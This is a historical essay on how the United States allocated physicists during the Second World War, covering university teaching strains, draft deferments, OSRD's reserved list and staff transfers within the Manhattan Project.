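At Harvard, the number of students taking physics courses rose from 420 to 484 in the middle of the 1941–42 year. With a third of the permanent staff gone, there were about 73 percent more students for each remaining member, although temporary instructors may have taught some of them.

The department responded by abolishing individual tutorials and the general examinations for its majors. It cut the number of beginning courses and taught through the summer. The remaining staff gave up their research time to teach.

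Harvard also rushed students through the elementary material. The Harvard Crimson's *Physics Courses Change* describes a new introductory sequence that saved a full year of study. One new course covered a year's work in half a year, meeting five days a week. Its 43 students had to go to Radcliffe, the neighboring women's college, because Harvard lacked the facilities. The department turned away 15 other applicants, more than a quarter of those who wanted the course.

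Advanced students learned different physics during the war. Harvard gave theory less emphasis to make room for electronics, and eleven seniors took a course in ultra-high-frequency techniques. This training prepared them for jobs in radar, but less well for the kind of research their professors had done before the war.

The University of Maine had similar trouble in electrical engineering. Four members of the department left for defense jobs at the end of the 1942–43 academic year, and the first soldiers in the Army program arrived on June 7. University of Maine's *World War II* also mentions that the local electric company lent a man to help with laboratory work for an earlier group of radar trainees. That June the university replaced its two semesters with four twelve-week terms. A teacher with the same weekly hours would have taught for 48 weeks a year instead of about 32.

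High schools also needed physics teachers. In January 1943 Massachusetts offered free courses to retrain teachers of other subjects in physics or mathematics, according to The Harvard Crimson's *State Offers Courses In Math and Physics*. The teachers attended for four hours on each of fifteen Saturdays. Sixty hours might have been enough for an experienced teacher to stay ahead of a class in elementary mechanics, but not to replace a university physicist such as Alvarez in supervising graduate students.

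Elementary teaching was much easier to staff than research. Colleges could use engineers, mathematicians and retrained schoolteachers to teach beginning physics, but almost none of them could lead a research group at a war laboratory. This is a good argument for sending experienced research physicists to the laboratories, provided that someone stayed to organize the teaching.

### What the physics societies asked for

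The American Association of Physics Teachers (AAPT) and the American Institute of Physics were the main organizations that spoke for physicists on teaching. The physicist Paul Klopsteg led the institute's War Policy Committee.

An American Association of Physics Teachers committee led by M. H. Trytten, with Homer Dodge as a member, wrote a report for the Office of Education on adapting physics teaching to the war. The association published it in 1942. Both men later directed the Office of Scientific Personnel, where they also had to deal with the shortage as recruiters. "The Schools in a Physicist's War," another report, published in 1943, discussed how high school science and mathematics could help with the manpower problem.

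The societies' most specific request was for equipment. Laboratory courses needed meters, vacuum tubes and other apparatus, which war laboratories and factories were also buying, with high priority ratings. As apparatus became harder to get, AAPT pressed through Klopsteg's committee for higher priorities for essential teaching equipment. It is unclear how much the government granted. Physics departments got federal money when physics was added to the war-training courses in 1941, but that was probably due as much to the needs of industry as to the societies.

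Student deferment was a bigger issue, and engineers were pressing for it too. Time's *Technical Deferment* reports that Edward Elliott, the president of Purdue and an official of the War Manpower Commission, received a resolution from an engineering committee asking for immediate, temporary deferment of students at recognized engineering schools. The engineers thought advice to local draft boards was not enough and wanted a national program for using the limited supply of new graduates.

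Ray Lyman Wilbur, the chancellor of Stanford, made a similar appeal for science students in April 1944. He chaired the committee that advised the War Department on the Army Specialized Training Program. According to The Ration Card's *Deferment Urged for Students* (2019), a summary of a news report, Wilbur said the number of science students had fallen to less than a third of normal. He asked for deferments for students in physics, chemistry and several other fields.

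He made this appeal when draft boards were already reviewing the deferments of men under 26 and the Army needed infantry for the invasion of Europe. The Army disbanded the whole basic engineering group of its college program, the largest group at Oregon State, according to 89th Infantry Division of World War II's *School of Engineering*. It had decided that these students were more useful as replacements at the front than in physics classes. The decision also relieved the colleges of many of the students they had been struggling to teach.

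### The fall in physics doctorates

When a laboratory hired a professor, it gained a physicist at once, but his university could then train fewer new ones. Laboratories also hired graduate students, some of whom finished their training years late or not at all.

*Physics PhD's* (Harmon, 1962) gives the number of physics doctorates American universities awarded each year. The last column of the table compares each year's number with the approximate prewar rate of 150.

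| Year | Physics doctorates | Difference from 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 144 | −6 |
| 1941 | 186 | +36 |
| 1942 | 155 | +5 |
| 1943 | 130 | −20 |
| 1944 | 63 | −87 |
| 1945 | 43 | −107 |
| 1946 | 71 | −79 |

Oppenheimer saw students leaving in the spring of 1941, but more physics doctorates were awarded that year than in any year before, perhaps because many students elsewhere hurried to finish before they took war jobs. The number stayed near normal until 1943 and then fell by half in a year. A doctorate took three or four years, so the lowest totals reflect students who left, or never started, in 1941 and 1942.

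From 1941 to 1946 the universities produced about 250 fewer physics doctorates than they would have at a steady 150 a year. If the number had grown by 7 percent a year, which Harmon gives as the long-term rate for doctorates in all fields, the gap would be about 500. The smaller estimate is more realistic, because physics doctorates had hardly grown since 1937.

### Whether the shortage hurt the war effort

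Science lost these physicists, or at least gained them later. The harm to the war effort is much less clear, because most of the missing doctorates would have come too late to matter. Someone who graduated in June 1944 had about fourteen months to work before Japan surrendered, and a June 1945 graduate had about ten weeks.

If everyone graduated in June and the war is taken to have ended in mid-August 1945, the shortfall of 1943 to 1945 deprived the war laboratories of about 170 years of work by physicists with doctorates. The extra graduates of 1941 and 1942 had been at work longer and supplied almost exactly the same amount, so measured by working time, the laboratories lost practically nothing.

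Even this calculation leaves out the work a student could do before he had his degree. Many of the missing graduates were already working on war projects, where a student a year short of his doctorate could do most of what a new PhD could. If he had stayed at his university until 1944, a laboratory would have lost two years of his work and gained a somewhat better-trained physicist near the end of the war. The delay also would not have eased the worst shortage, which was of people who could lead research, because a student who finished in 1944 would not have been ready to lead it until the late 1940s.

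The people making these decisions in 1942 did not know when the war would end. If it had lasted until 1948, the laboratories would have been short of several hundred young physicists, and the early recruiting might have looked reckless. It would have been sensible to prepare somewhat for a long war, for example by leaving a few good supervisors at the larger graduate schools. But Wilbur warned of a shortage in the years just after the war, which suggests that by April 1944 even an advocate of deferments did not think he could argue that they were needed to win the war.

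The loss of physics teachers may have done more damage than the loss of doctorates, though there is little sign that a lack of teachers held up the use of a major weapon. The armed forces needed thousands of people who could maintain radar sets, and a poorly taught technician could leave a good set out of action. Harvard was turning people away from elementary physics in 1942. But colleges found other ways to teach most of this material, and Harvard alone trained thousands of officers in a year.

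After the war the number of physics doctorates recovered quickly, to 148 in 1947 and 319 in 1949. Many of the new graduates were presumably finishing degrees that the war had interrupted. Physics Today's *Physics Doctorates* gives 1,483 for the 1940s as a whole, or almost 150 a year. But doctorates in all the physical sciences rose by 28 percent from the 1930s to the 1940s, and those in physics by only 11 percent. If physics had grown at the same rate, about 230 more physicists would have earned doctorates during the decade.

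Research had stopped too, much as Oppenheimer predicted. Rabi, back at Columbia as chairman of the physics department, rejected the popular idea that the war had greatly advanced science. In an article quoted in Time's *Detour*, he wrote that a physicist coming home had little new literature to read, because his own dusty files held "virtually the last words written upon the subject."

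## The attempt at central allocation and the reserved list, 1942–1945

In the fall of 1942 Conant was arranging the release of physicists to Los Alamos one at a time. On October 16, about two weeks before Oppenheimer requested Robert Bacher, Bush proposed a national committee to Paul McNutt, chairman of the War Manpower Commission. The committee would recommend where research workers should go and help scientists obtain draft deferments based on their work.

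### Why local boards decided

The U.S. Congress (1940) passed the Selective Training and Service Act on September 16, making men between 21 and 36 liable for military service. Conant had got a section into the first draft of the bill that deferred all physicists, chemists, doctors and dentists, along with students in those fields, but the military insisted on dropping it. The final act ruled out deferring whole occupations, apart from ministers and divinity students. Reichmann noted in *Enlistments To Cut Draft* (1940), a news report on the new rules, that the First World War draft had granted blanket exemptions.

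Local boards therefore judged each man's case separately. Baxter gives the number of boards as 6,800, while *Allocating Labor Supply*, a chapter of an official history of war production, gives about 6,500. Conant complained in 1944 that Selective Service headquarters had "nothing but moral suasion" with which to influence the boards.

Local draft boards suited the country in 1940 because Americans wanted every citizen to sacrifice equally and trusted local people to judge individual cases fairly. Labor also seemed plentiful, with about 9 million people unemployed that July. But a local board had little way of knowing whether a radar laboratory could replace one of its physicists, especially when his work was secret.

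Conant wanted a competent authority to decide whether a young scientist went to the foxhole or the laboratory. He thought the scientist should not have to make that choice, or be allowed to. Bush liked to cite Henry Moseley, a brilliant young British physicist who had studied the atomic nucleus. Britain let him go to the front in the First World War, and he soon died in action.

Before Pearl Harbor, OSRD and its contractors had no trouble getting deferments. Afterwards, draft boards were stricter about whether a man could be replaced, and Bush set up a unit in Irvin Stewart's office to help contractors with their requests. By the end of 1942 the unit had endorsed requests for 3,602 scientists and technicians, and all but sixteen got their deferments. So the draft was doing OSRD little harm when Bush wrote to McNutt. He was worried about a long war and thought few more young men could become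 effective researchers before it ended.

### Bush's plan and McNutt's reply

Bush had already tried once to organize scientists nationally. In January 1942 he and Conant planned a Scientific Corps with the help of Robert Sproul, president of the University of California. Higher officials preferred an Army Specialist Corps, which did not last long.

Under the October plan, the committee would keep a reserved list of professional-grade workers in weapons research and military medicine. It would send information about these workers to draft boards and the armed services so that the workers could stay in research. It would also study which agencies needed scientists and recommend moving people on the list between projects as needs changed. Bush did not want scientists to have to request their own deferments or decide for themselves where they would be most useful.

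The committee, however, could only make recommendations. Laboratory directors could still keep their physicists, physicists could decline to move, and draft boards could ignore the list.

McNutt answered on February 26, 1943, more than four months later. He accepted everyone Bush nominated, and the Committee on Scientific Research Personnel was at work by April 8. Its members represented the armed services, OSRD, the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, the War Production Board's research office and the National Roster. Carmichael became chairman, and his staff at the Roster kept the list.

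Los Alamos was open by April 8. Conant and Oppenheimer had already negotiated with the MIT Radiation Laboratory over most of the senior men they wanted, so the committee was too late to help with the dispute where it would have been most useful.

### Whether the committee moved anyone

The committee probably moved few physicists between projects, perhaps none. Baxter considered the reserved list fundamentally important and wrote that draft boards respected it until 1944, but he mentioned no transfers. Los Alamos continued to recruit as it had before. Illinois did not release Donald Kerst until August 1943, four months after the committee began work.

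The committee could protect physicists from the draft much more easily than it could move them between projects. Every employer wanted deferments for its staff, so the committee's members could agree on those. A transfer would have taken a physicist from one project to help another, and several members came from agencies that needed scientists themselves. Secrecy was probably another obstacle, because nobody could sensibly compare a physicist's value in radar with his value at Los Alamos without knowing what Los Alamos was working on.

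The War Manpower Commission had little success in moving other workers either. Under its local plans, employers in essential industries agreed not to hire workers from one another unless the workers had certificates of availability. A worker whose employer refused him a certificate could get himself fired or ask the United States Employment Service for one. In November 1943 the refusal rate was 2.3 percent in the San Francisco Bay area and 8.3 percent in Los Angeles. When the commission tried in early 1945 to shift workers from less essential to more essential plants, the program collapsed in New Bedford, Massachusetts, and moved relatively few people elsewhere.

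The draft rules did create one way to move a physicist to another laboratory when he would otherwise have gone into the Army. *A New Deferment Procedure for Mathematicians*, by the American Mathematical Society's secretary (Kline, 1943), explained the rules that Selective Service had issued in September for 149 critical occupations. If a board refused to defer a man in one of these occupations, it had to send his case to the Employment Service and wait 30 days before calling him up. The local employment office could certify that his present employer needed him or place him in another critical job, in which case his new employer had ten days to request a deferment.

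This procedure replaced a simpler one, in which a National Committee on Physicists and Mathematicians had, since April 1943, advised draft boards directly on deferments and appealed against refusals. Selective Service ended the committee's role despite strong protests from both professions.

The Employment Service was supposed to refer scientific cases to the National Roster, but Stone and Kline warned in *Mathematicians and the New Selective Service Regulations* (1944) that its offices were not doing so. They advised department chairmen to register their vacancies with the Service even though it probably had no mathematicians to send, because its offices would otherwise have no reason to believe there was a shortage.

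### The National Service Act

Bush and Conant would have preferred a National Service Act, which would have made civilians as well as soldiers liable for whatever war service the government assigned them. Grenville Clark, who had led the campaign for the 1940 draft, was its chief advocate. He won over Henry Stimson and Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War (Fairchild and Grossman, *The Army and Industrial Manpower*, 1959). In 1942 a subcommittee of the War Manpower Commission drafted a bill. Representatives of business and labor helped revise it to cover men from 18 to 65 and women from 18 to 50, but they thought it was too early to pass such a law.

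That November Clark suggested Conant to Roosevelt as one of several possible directors of national service, although Patterson was his first choice. Polls showed that most people favored assigning workers to jobs. But on December 30 Roosevelt said he was not prepared to go ahead in the near future. Senator Warren Austin and Representative James Wadsworth introduced a bill anyway in February 1943, and it died in committee.

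Roosevelt endorsed national service in January 1944, but unions, industry and farmers opposed it, and a new version of the bill also died in committee. In 1945 the House passed a narrower bill to direct men of draft age into essential work. The Senate passed a much weaker one, and the two houses had not agreed when the war in Europe ended.

The timing worked against Bush and Conant. According to *Allocating Labor Supply*, Congress would not seriously consider national service in 1941 and 1942 because there was not yet a general labor shortage. When one appeared in the fall of 1943, many people thought the worst of the war was over. Physicists had been scarce since the spring of 1941, but the bills covered the whole labor force, and a shortage of a few thousand specialists would not decide how Congress voted.

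The Austin-Wadsworth bill also probably would not have given Conant the competent authority he wanted. Under the 1944 version, the Selective Service System would have classified workers and assigned them to jobs, with appeals going through its usual process. The local boards that struggled to judge whether a physicist was replaceable might then have had to choose which laboratory he worked in.

J. Douglas Brown, an adviser in the War Department, raised the broader objection that the losses caused by compulsion might exceed the gains. This objection is especially strong for research leaders. Even if the government had ordered Isidor Rabi to New Mexico, it could not have made him do his best work on a weapon he did not want to build.

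Compulsion would have been more useful against reluctant employers. Under it, Illinois could not have kept Kerst for nine months. It could also have brought in people from jobs outside war work. Bush believed that under a National Service Act, young scientists and engineers would have been moving from such jobs to OSRD in 1944 instead of going into the Army.

Many scientists who had served in uniform came to agree with him. In an Army survey, *Scientists in Uniform, World War II* (Delo 1948), 2,176 respondents suggested how to allocate scientists in a future war. About 60 percent wanted some form of national pool with directed assignment, and only 0.1 percent wanted to keep the wartime draft system. Because these respondents had chosen to comment, they were probably more dissatisfied than most.

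### The crisis of 1944

In early 1944 the Army decided that it mainly needed combat replacements, as young as possible. On February 1 about 998,000 men under 26 had occupational deferments. Of these, 910,000 were not fathers, but 562,400 of them worked in agriculture, which Congress protected. The other 348,000 or so were fewer than the draft had been taking each month the previous fall.

On February 26, a year after McNutt's reply to Bush, Roosevelt ordered a review of all occupational deferments, particularly those of men under 26. State directors of Selective Service already had to endorse most deferments for men aged 18 to 21, and the new policy gave them similar control over those aged 22 to 25. The directors' first reaction threatened the deferments of every scientist under 26 on an OSRD contract, including those on the reserved list.

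The MIT Radiation Laboratory had a great deal to lose because 290 of its 925 men with staff ratings on March 8 were under 26. The laboratory had nominated all but five of those 290 for the reserved list.

Bush thought he and the War and Navy Departments were on the way to solving the problem when he left for the West Coast on March 10. While he was away, McNutt set up a new committee on deferments for men under 26. The agencies on it became "claimants", which could certify their own projects as essential and name people in each state to endorse requests for key men. They included the Army, the Navy, the War Production Board and the agencies in charge of oil, coal, rubber, food and transport, but not OSRD. The agencies' quotas added up to 40,000 deferments, or about one for every nine of the 348,000 men.

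When Bush returned on March 31, he found his organization's morale "at an all-time low." The Army and Navy were asking him for large new research programs, but he could not expand his staff and might lose many of the people he had.

The services were ready to certify nearly all of OSRD's projects, since they had asked for most of the work, and Bush was even eager to cut some marginal projects. But he argued that if only the Army and Navy could certify research, OSRD could no longer pursue an idea that they did not want. His example was the DUKW, an amphibious truck in which the services had at first shown no interest.

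The pressure to draft more men eased in early April, when the Army found that it had miscounted its strength by several hundred thousand men and had already exceeded its target size for July. Draft calls fell considerably in the following months. This probably made it easier for the War Department to support Bush, but it did not immediately help the laboratory at MIT. The state director in Massachusetts told the laboratory that he intended to refuse deferments to at least fifty radar experts on the reserved list. The Army, the Navy or Carmichael's committee had endorsed each of MIT's requests, but their endorsements were not binding.

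Karl Compton wrote to Patterson on May 11 that losing these men would be "a major disaster." He said that 35 percent of the laboratory's staff were under 26, compared with 31 percent (290 of 925) in the March figures. The laboratory may have hired more young people since March, or Compton may have counted the staff differently. The difference hardly affects his argument, because either figure is about a third.

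Fifty men were only about 5 percent of those with staff ratings, so the laboratory would have survived losing them, but particular groups could have been damaged much more. Compton described a team of nineteen researchers on a project the United States had undertaken for itself and Britain, with a priority just below the highest. Seventeen of them were under 26, and he doubted that another dozen people in the world could do the job. He was arguing for his own laboratory, but his claim is plausible because microwave radar was so new.

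Bush and Patterson had met on May 6 and agreed completely. With support from the War and Navy Departments, OSRD became a claimant agency on May 11, and Bush joined McNutt's committee. The reserved list seemed lost for three more days. Then General Lucius Clay, head of materiel for the Army Service Forces, spoke under instructions at a meeting of the state directors, and they gave in. OSRD's leaders dealt with the crisis until August. Nobody attacked the reserved list when the draft turned to men aged 26 to 29 in January 1945.

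### Sixty-four men

OSRD's personnel office recorded that the agency and its contractors requested deferments for 9,766 people during the war and lost 64 of them to the draft, or about one in 150. Most of the losses threatened in 1944 did not happen.

Baxter warned against judging the system by this figure. OSRD and its contractors requested no deferments for many able young men because they thought the requests would fail. OSRD also avoided hiring many others, and hundreds or perhaps thousands of scientists it needed chose to join the armed services.

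In March 1943 Roosevelt ordered an extra review of deferments for federal employees, and from then on Bush appointed no civil servants under thirty. But the contractors, who employed most of the scientists, kept using young men, including the 290 at MIT.

The Army's survey supports Baxter's point about volunteers. Delo counted 15,157 scientists and engineers who reported military service. About a quarter of them, some 3,850 people, had been drafted, sixty times the number OSRD lost. The rest had enlisted, been called from the reserves or accepted commissions. Most of the 15,157 were not physicists, and many would have been little use in a research laboratory, so the survey cannot show how many OSRD could have used.

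It was hard to distinguish scientists from science graduates. *'The Danger Lies in the Future'*, by the historian Rebecca Stone (2026), reports that M. H. Trytten of the Office of Scientific Personnel blamed this difficulty for the breakdown of early attempts to defer people by their qualifications. A man with a new bachelor's degree in physics might become an excellent radar designer within months, but on paper he looked much like any other graduate.

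The people OSRD did without were mostly young and would have filled junior posts. Their absence probably slowed some projects, but it did much less to worsen the shortage of research leaders, because most leaders were older and the great majority of men over 30 kept their deferments until the end of the war.

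## Moving physicists within the bomb project, 1943–1945

The leaders of the bomb project could shut down one laboratory's work and send its staff to another, as they did at Princeton in February 1943. The committee that Bush and McNutt set up that year, which began work two months later, could only recommend that a physicist change projects.

### The Princeton isotron

In December 1941 Henry Smyth and Robert Wilson had begun testing the isotron, Wilson's device for separating uranium-235. A steady voltage gives all the charged uranium atoms the same energy. Their speed then varies with the inverse square root of their mass, so uranium-235 atoms travel about 0.6 percent faster than uranium-238 atoms. A second, rapidly changing voltage gathers the atoms into bunches. At a certain distance the lighter and heavier bunches arrive at different times, and a timed sideways field pushes the lighter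 ones into a separate collector.

The isotron worked on a small scale, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly, but when the research stopped, nobody had fully investigated whether it would work in a factory. By then the Army had chosen another electromagnetic method, Lawrence's, for a large plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Los Alamos, meanwhile, had no team to run its cyclotron.

David Hawkins, who wrote the Manhattan District's history of Los Alamos, records that Wilson's group first went to Harvard, where they learned to operate the cyclotron and then took it apart for shipment to New Mexico. Three carloads of apparatus also went from Princeton to Los Alamos. The physicists left so suddenly and with so little explanation that their landlords were baffled, especially when the men's letters kept arriving with Princeton postmarks.

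With the isotron project closed, Smyth could hardly make the usual argument against a release, that losing Wilson would delay the work. The group also moved as a unit, so Wilson did not have to recruit and train a new one. Closing the project also meant giving up a possible substitute for Lawrence's method, a loss that would have mattered a great deal if the Oak Ridge plant had failed.

### What Groves could and could not order

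After the Army took over OSRD's uranium contracts in the spring of 1943, Groves commanded the whole project under the Military Policy Committee. He kept most of its scientists ignorant of work at other sites. In *Here's your damned organization chart*, Seidel quotes Edward Condon, Oppenheimer's deputy, who resigned in April 1943 partly over this policy. Condon told Oppenheimer that it meant doing a very hard job with "three hands tied behind your back."

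Secrecy made technical work harder, but Groves and Conant knew about the work at every site. Unlike DuBridge, they could compare how useful a physicist was in his current job with how useful he would be at Los Alamos.

The sites also depended on one another. Chicago's reactor research would be useless for a weapon unless Los Alamos could make a bomb out of plutonium, so a Chicago director who gave up a physicist might be helping his own work succeed. The MIT Radiation Laboratory got nothing comparable when it gave up Bacher. This dependence was probably more important than having a single owner, because Bush paid for radar, rockets and fuzes and still had to bargain with the directors of those laboratories.

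Some moves were simpler because the physicist did not have to change employers. The University of Chicago ran both the Metallurgical Laboratory and the research laboratory at Oak Ridge, and the University of California held the contracts for both Berkeley and Los Alamos.

Groves did not employ the project's civilians. According to the Manhattan District's personnel history, contractors generally recruited their own staff, and the District reviewed and coordinated their efforts. The District often paid scientists more than it thought justified because the project could not succeed without them. Civilians could also quit. Los Alamos recruited 219 machinists in November and December 1944, and a third of them had left by January. Well over half of those who left cited living conditions.

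Soldiers had no such choice. In May 1943 the Manhattan District received permission to use 334 enlisted men, mainly to keep technical workers whom it could no longer protect from the draft. Its Special Engineer Detachment later took in scientists and technicians from the rest of the Army. By the time the first atomic bomb fell on Japan, the District had individually selected more than 3,600 of them. At Los Alamos in May 1945, 29 percent of the detachment had college degrees, and a few had doctorates. The detachment was a good source of junior staff but could supply few experienced research leaders.

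### Following the reactors and separation plants

The first large movement of staff out of the Chicago laboratory came after Fermi's group achieved a chain reaction in its reactor in December 1942. The American Institute of Physics dates the main dispersal from 1943. Some staff went to the Argonne Forest outside Chicago, where they had rebuilt and enlarged the reactor. Others went to the pilot reactor at Oak Ridge, to the full-scale plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington, or to Los Alamos.

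Physicists moved to where their knowledge was next needed. The Oak Ridge reactor started in November 1943, eleven months after the first one in Chicago, and people who had measured neutrons there could help run it. DuPont, the chemical company that built Hanford, had engineers for the construction but few people who understood reactors.

Hanford still needed physicists after the reactor design was finished. Its first reactor started in September 1944 and soon lost power for no obvious reason. John Wheeler, a theorist from the Chicago project, was there and helped work out that fission was producing a form of xenon that absorbed enough neutrons to stop the chain reaction. DuPont's engineers had left room for extra uranium, which was enough to overcome the effect. If Groves had sent every reactor physicist to Los Alamos that summer, the plutonium might have arrived much later.

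Berkeley's physicists went to Oak Ridge for similar reasons. Lawrence's magnetic separators were delicate vacuum machines, and the plant's operator, the Tennessee Eastman Corporation, had experience with chemicals but not cyclotrons. Lawrence sent some of his staff to help start the equipment and improve its output. He also continued research at Berkeley, so the plant and the laboratory competed for some of the same people.

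Columbia's project worked on gaseous diffusion, which pumps a uranium gas through porous barriers that let the lighter molecules pass slightly faster. Making a suitable barrier was mainly a problem for chemists and engineers, who were still struggling with it in early 1944. Columbia also brought in staff from elsewhere, including Hugh Taylor, a Princeton chemist who became associate director of its experimental plant in 1943. Los Alamos got some of Columbia's technically trained soldiers in the fall of 1944, after the diffusion plant's design was largely settled.

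The Navy also lent officers trained in engineering, chemistry or physics to the District for its operating plants. Their number rose from three in March 1944 to 145 in July. They began to leave in November as the District found civilians to replace them.

### The chemists nobody could assign

Los Alamos had more trouble getting chemists and metallurgists from elsewhere in the District than might be expected within a single organization. In May 1943 a review committee recommended that Los Alamos do the final purification of plutonium, although Chicago's chemists were already studying the problem. The committee estimated that this would take thirty more chemists and technicians.

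Many of the best candidates already worked for other parts of the bomb project. Hawkins writes that the difficulties of recruiting them were almost insurmountable because nobody had the authority to decide where they should work. In July, the District appointed Charles Thomas of the Monsanto Chemical Company as coordinator. He set up communication between the laboratories and settled their competing claims for scarce materials, but he did not settle their claims for staff.

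Groves presumably could have settled the claims himself, but a general in charge of several enormous construction projects was unlikely to decide where each metallurgist should work, and he had not given the job to anyone else. In this respect the District in 1943 was not much better organized than OSRD.

The chemists began to move to Los Alamos when their work was transferred there. Los Alamos finished a dust-free laboratory building in December 1943, and by April 1944 about twenty men had come from Berkeley, Chicago and Iowa State College at Ames. They had all been researching purification, so their old projects had less reason to keep them. Four others came from Caltech when an unrelated project there ended. The chemistry and metallurgy division grew from about twenty people in June 1943 to about 400 in 1945.

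### Scientists from Britain

The British mission supplied experienced scientists without taking them from American laboratories. Britain had started its own bomb research early, but so many of its physicists and factories were busy with other war work that it could not match the American program. In the fall of 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill discussed closer cooperation, and a joint committee in Washington then decided to send many British scientists to the United States. According to F. G. Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (1999), a short Department of Energy history, they went to every Manhattan Project site. Mark Oliphant, whose laboratory had produced the magnetron, led the group at Berkeley.

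Otto Frisch and Ernest Titterton were the first members of the British mission to reach Los Alamos, in December 1943. The resident mission eventually included seven experimental nuclear physicists, five theorists, five explosives experts and two electronics experts. These nineteen scientists outnumbered the fifteen physicists whom Oppenheimer's own requests had brought in.

James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron, came in early 1944 to lead the mission. The British joined existing groups in almost every division, so they could fill particular gaps, though at first it was unclear whether Chadwick would run a separate British group and choose its problems. When Edward Teller left the main work on implosion in mid-1944 to concentrate on a hydrogen bomb, Rudolf Peierls took over his theory group. Frisch led the experiments on critical masses from August.

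Some of the British scientists were experienced in the flow of liquids and gases, which is a useful guide to how metal behaves under an explosion. Los Alamos had plenty of nuclear physicists but hardly anyone with that experience. G. I. Taylor, a British consultant, showed the laboratory's scientists that when a light material pushes a heavier one, the boundary between them becomes unstable. This affected both the bomb's design and predictions of its explosion.

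### The failure of the plutonium gun

Until the summer of 1944, Los Alamos organized most of its work around gun bombs. A gun bomb fires one piece of uranium or plutonium into another to form a mass large enough to explode. If a stray neutron starts the chain reaction before the pieces are fully together, the bomb blows itself apart and releases little energy.

Reactor-made plutonium contains some plutonium-240, which forms when plutonium-239 absorbs a neutron without splitting. Plutonium-240 nuclei split on their own fairly often and release neutrons. Emilio Segrè's group had begun measuring this process, called spontaneous fission, at Berkeley before moving to Los Alamos in 1943. When the group tested plutonium from the Oak Ridge reactor, it found a rate far too high for a gun-type bomb.

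The danger depends on how many stray neutrons appear while the pieces are coming together. If they appear at random, the chance of having none is

probability = e^(−neutrons per second × assembly time)

Suppose the plutonium produces 50,000 neutrons a second that could start a chain reaction. If the gun needs a ten-thousandth of a second to bring the plutonium together, five would appear on average, and the chance of none would be less than 1 percent. If explosives could squeeze the plutonium together in two millionths of a second, the chance of none would be about 90 percent.

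That second method was implosion, in which a shell of explosives compresses a ball of plutonium from all sides at once. Los Alamos had studied it since 1943 as a difficult alternative to the gun. It was now the only way to use the plutonium that Hanford was about to produce. The uranium gun still worked, but Oak Ridge was separating uranium-235 slowly.

According to Atomic Archive, Oppenheimer decided in July 1944 to reorganize the laboratory. Hawkins dates the reorganization itself to August. Bacher took charge of a new Weapon Physics Division and George Kistiakowsky of an Explosives Division. According to *Weapon Physics Division*, Bacher's staff had orders to experiment with critical masses and invent ways of studying an implosion.

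Physicists were suddenly in demand because nobody knew the best way to observe metal changing shape in millionths of a second inside an explosion. Bacher's division tried five methods and gave each its own group. One, the RaLa method, used a strongly radioactive source at the center of a test sphere. As the explosion squeezed the surrounding metal, the metal absorbed more radiation, and detectors outside recorded the drop in what got through. The source came from the research laboratory at Oak Ridge, so Los Alamos could not take everyone from there without hurting its own experiments.

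### Reinforcements in the fall of 1944

Los Alamos drew its first reinforcements for implosion from its own staff. Abandoning the plutonium gun freed chemists and physicists, and in September the laboratory also suspended its work on liquid deuterium, a possible fuel for the hydrogen bomb. Earl Long, who had led the deuterium work, took charge of the machine shops and helped recruit.

Long and Bacher then visited the District's other sites with C. D. Shane, who had come from the Berkeley Radiation Laboratory that summer to run the personnel office. They obtained what Hawkins calls a considerable group of civilian scientists from Chicago and Oak Ridge, as well as technical soldiers from Oak Ridge and Columbia. Atomic Archive credits Conant with sending as many scientists from Chicago and Oak Ridge as those sites could spare. He had spent the fall of 1942 asking directors outside the project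 to give up a few named men, but now he could draw on laboratories within it.

The table shows five physicists who moved from Chicago during 1944. The dates and posts come from the American Institute of Physics and Hawkins.

| Physicist | Position at Chicago | Arrival or first known post at Los Alamos | Work at Los Alamos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luis Alvarez | Staff member, 1943–44 | June 1944 | RaLa tests, then electric detonators |
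| Enrico Fermi | Director of the Argonne laboratory | Early September 1944 | Associate director for research and theory |
| Samuel Allison | Director of the Metallurgical Laboratory | November 1944 | Chaired two committees that scheduled the implosion work |
| Herbert Anderson | Physicist in Fermi's group | 1944 | Led a group studying fission |
| Philip Morrison | Staff member, 1943–44 | 1944 | One of two project engineers for the bomb's central assembly |

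Moving a physicist between two laboratories under Groves was not always faster than recruiting one from outside the bomb project. Oppenheimer put both Bacher and Fermi on his list in November 1942. Bacher left the radar laboratory about seven months later, but Fermi stayed at Chicago for 22 months. Groves needed Fermi at Chicago while the reactors were still being developed and at Los Alamos afterwards, and he could arrange the move for when the reactor work was nearly done.

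In December 1944 Allison began running a conference at Los Alamos that assigned experiments, shop time and the scarce supplies of uranium and plutonium. From March 1945 he also chaired the Cowpuncher Committee, named for its task, which was to "ride herd on" the implosion program. Los Alamos had few good administrators who also understood the physics, and Allison had just spent seventeen months directing a laboratory of about 2,000 people.

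Housing limited how many people could come to Los Alamos. In December 1944 contractors finished a third group of houses, and the Army decided to build no more apartments for the time being. The laboratory reserved family housing for workers it could not get otherwise, including scientists. It paid machinists an extra $100 a month to leave their families behind. Soldiers were easier to house because married enlisted men could not bring their wives.

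### Less to do at Chicago

The Chicago laboratories continued under new directors. Walter Zinn replaced Fermi at Argonne, and Joyce Stearns, a physicist at the Metallurgical Laboratory since 1942, replaced Allison as its director. Fermi and Allison left when most of the urgent reactor work was over, so neither laboratory lost its main task when its director left.

By the fall of 1944 the Oak Ridge reactor had been running for almost a year and DuPont was operating Hanford. Chicago's scientists still did research for both sites and studied the health effects of radiation, but many of those who had designed the reactors had much less urgent work. Some turned to postwar planning, and in November a committee under Zay Jeffries, a metallurgist from General Electric, finished a report on the prospects of nuclear research and industry. Fermi was a member, although he had already moved to Los Alamos.

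Not everyone with spare time at Chicago was useful to Los Alamos, which wanted particular skills in electronics and fast measurements. An expert on reactor cooling might know nothing about explosives. Eugene Wigner and Leo Szilard both stayed at Chicago into 1945. The Chicago laboratory also needed some of its best people in case something went wrong at Hanford, as it did within days of the first reactor's start.

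Directors inside the District had protected their staff when their own work was urgent. Smyth had objected to losing his best Princeton physicists in 1942, and Lawrence apparently refused to release Franz Kurie. Conant's task in the fall of 1944 was easier mainly because the laboratories giving up physicists were past their busiest period. If the plutonium gun had failed a year earlier, when Chicago was starting the Oak Ridge reactor and designing Hanford's, he would probably have met much stronger resistance.

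### Late help from radar and rockets

Oppenheimer asked for Alvarez in November 1942, when Alvarez was at MIT, but Alvarez went to Chicago in 1943 and spent some months there before moving to Los Alamos. By June 1944 he was leading a group at Los Alamos. The implosion bomb needed detonators that would all fire at almost exactly the same instant, and Alvarez's years of work with short electrical pulses in radar had prepared him well to develop them.

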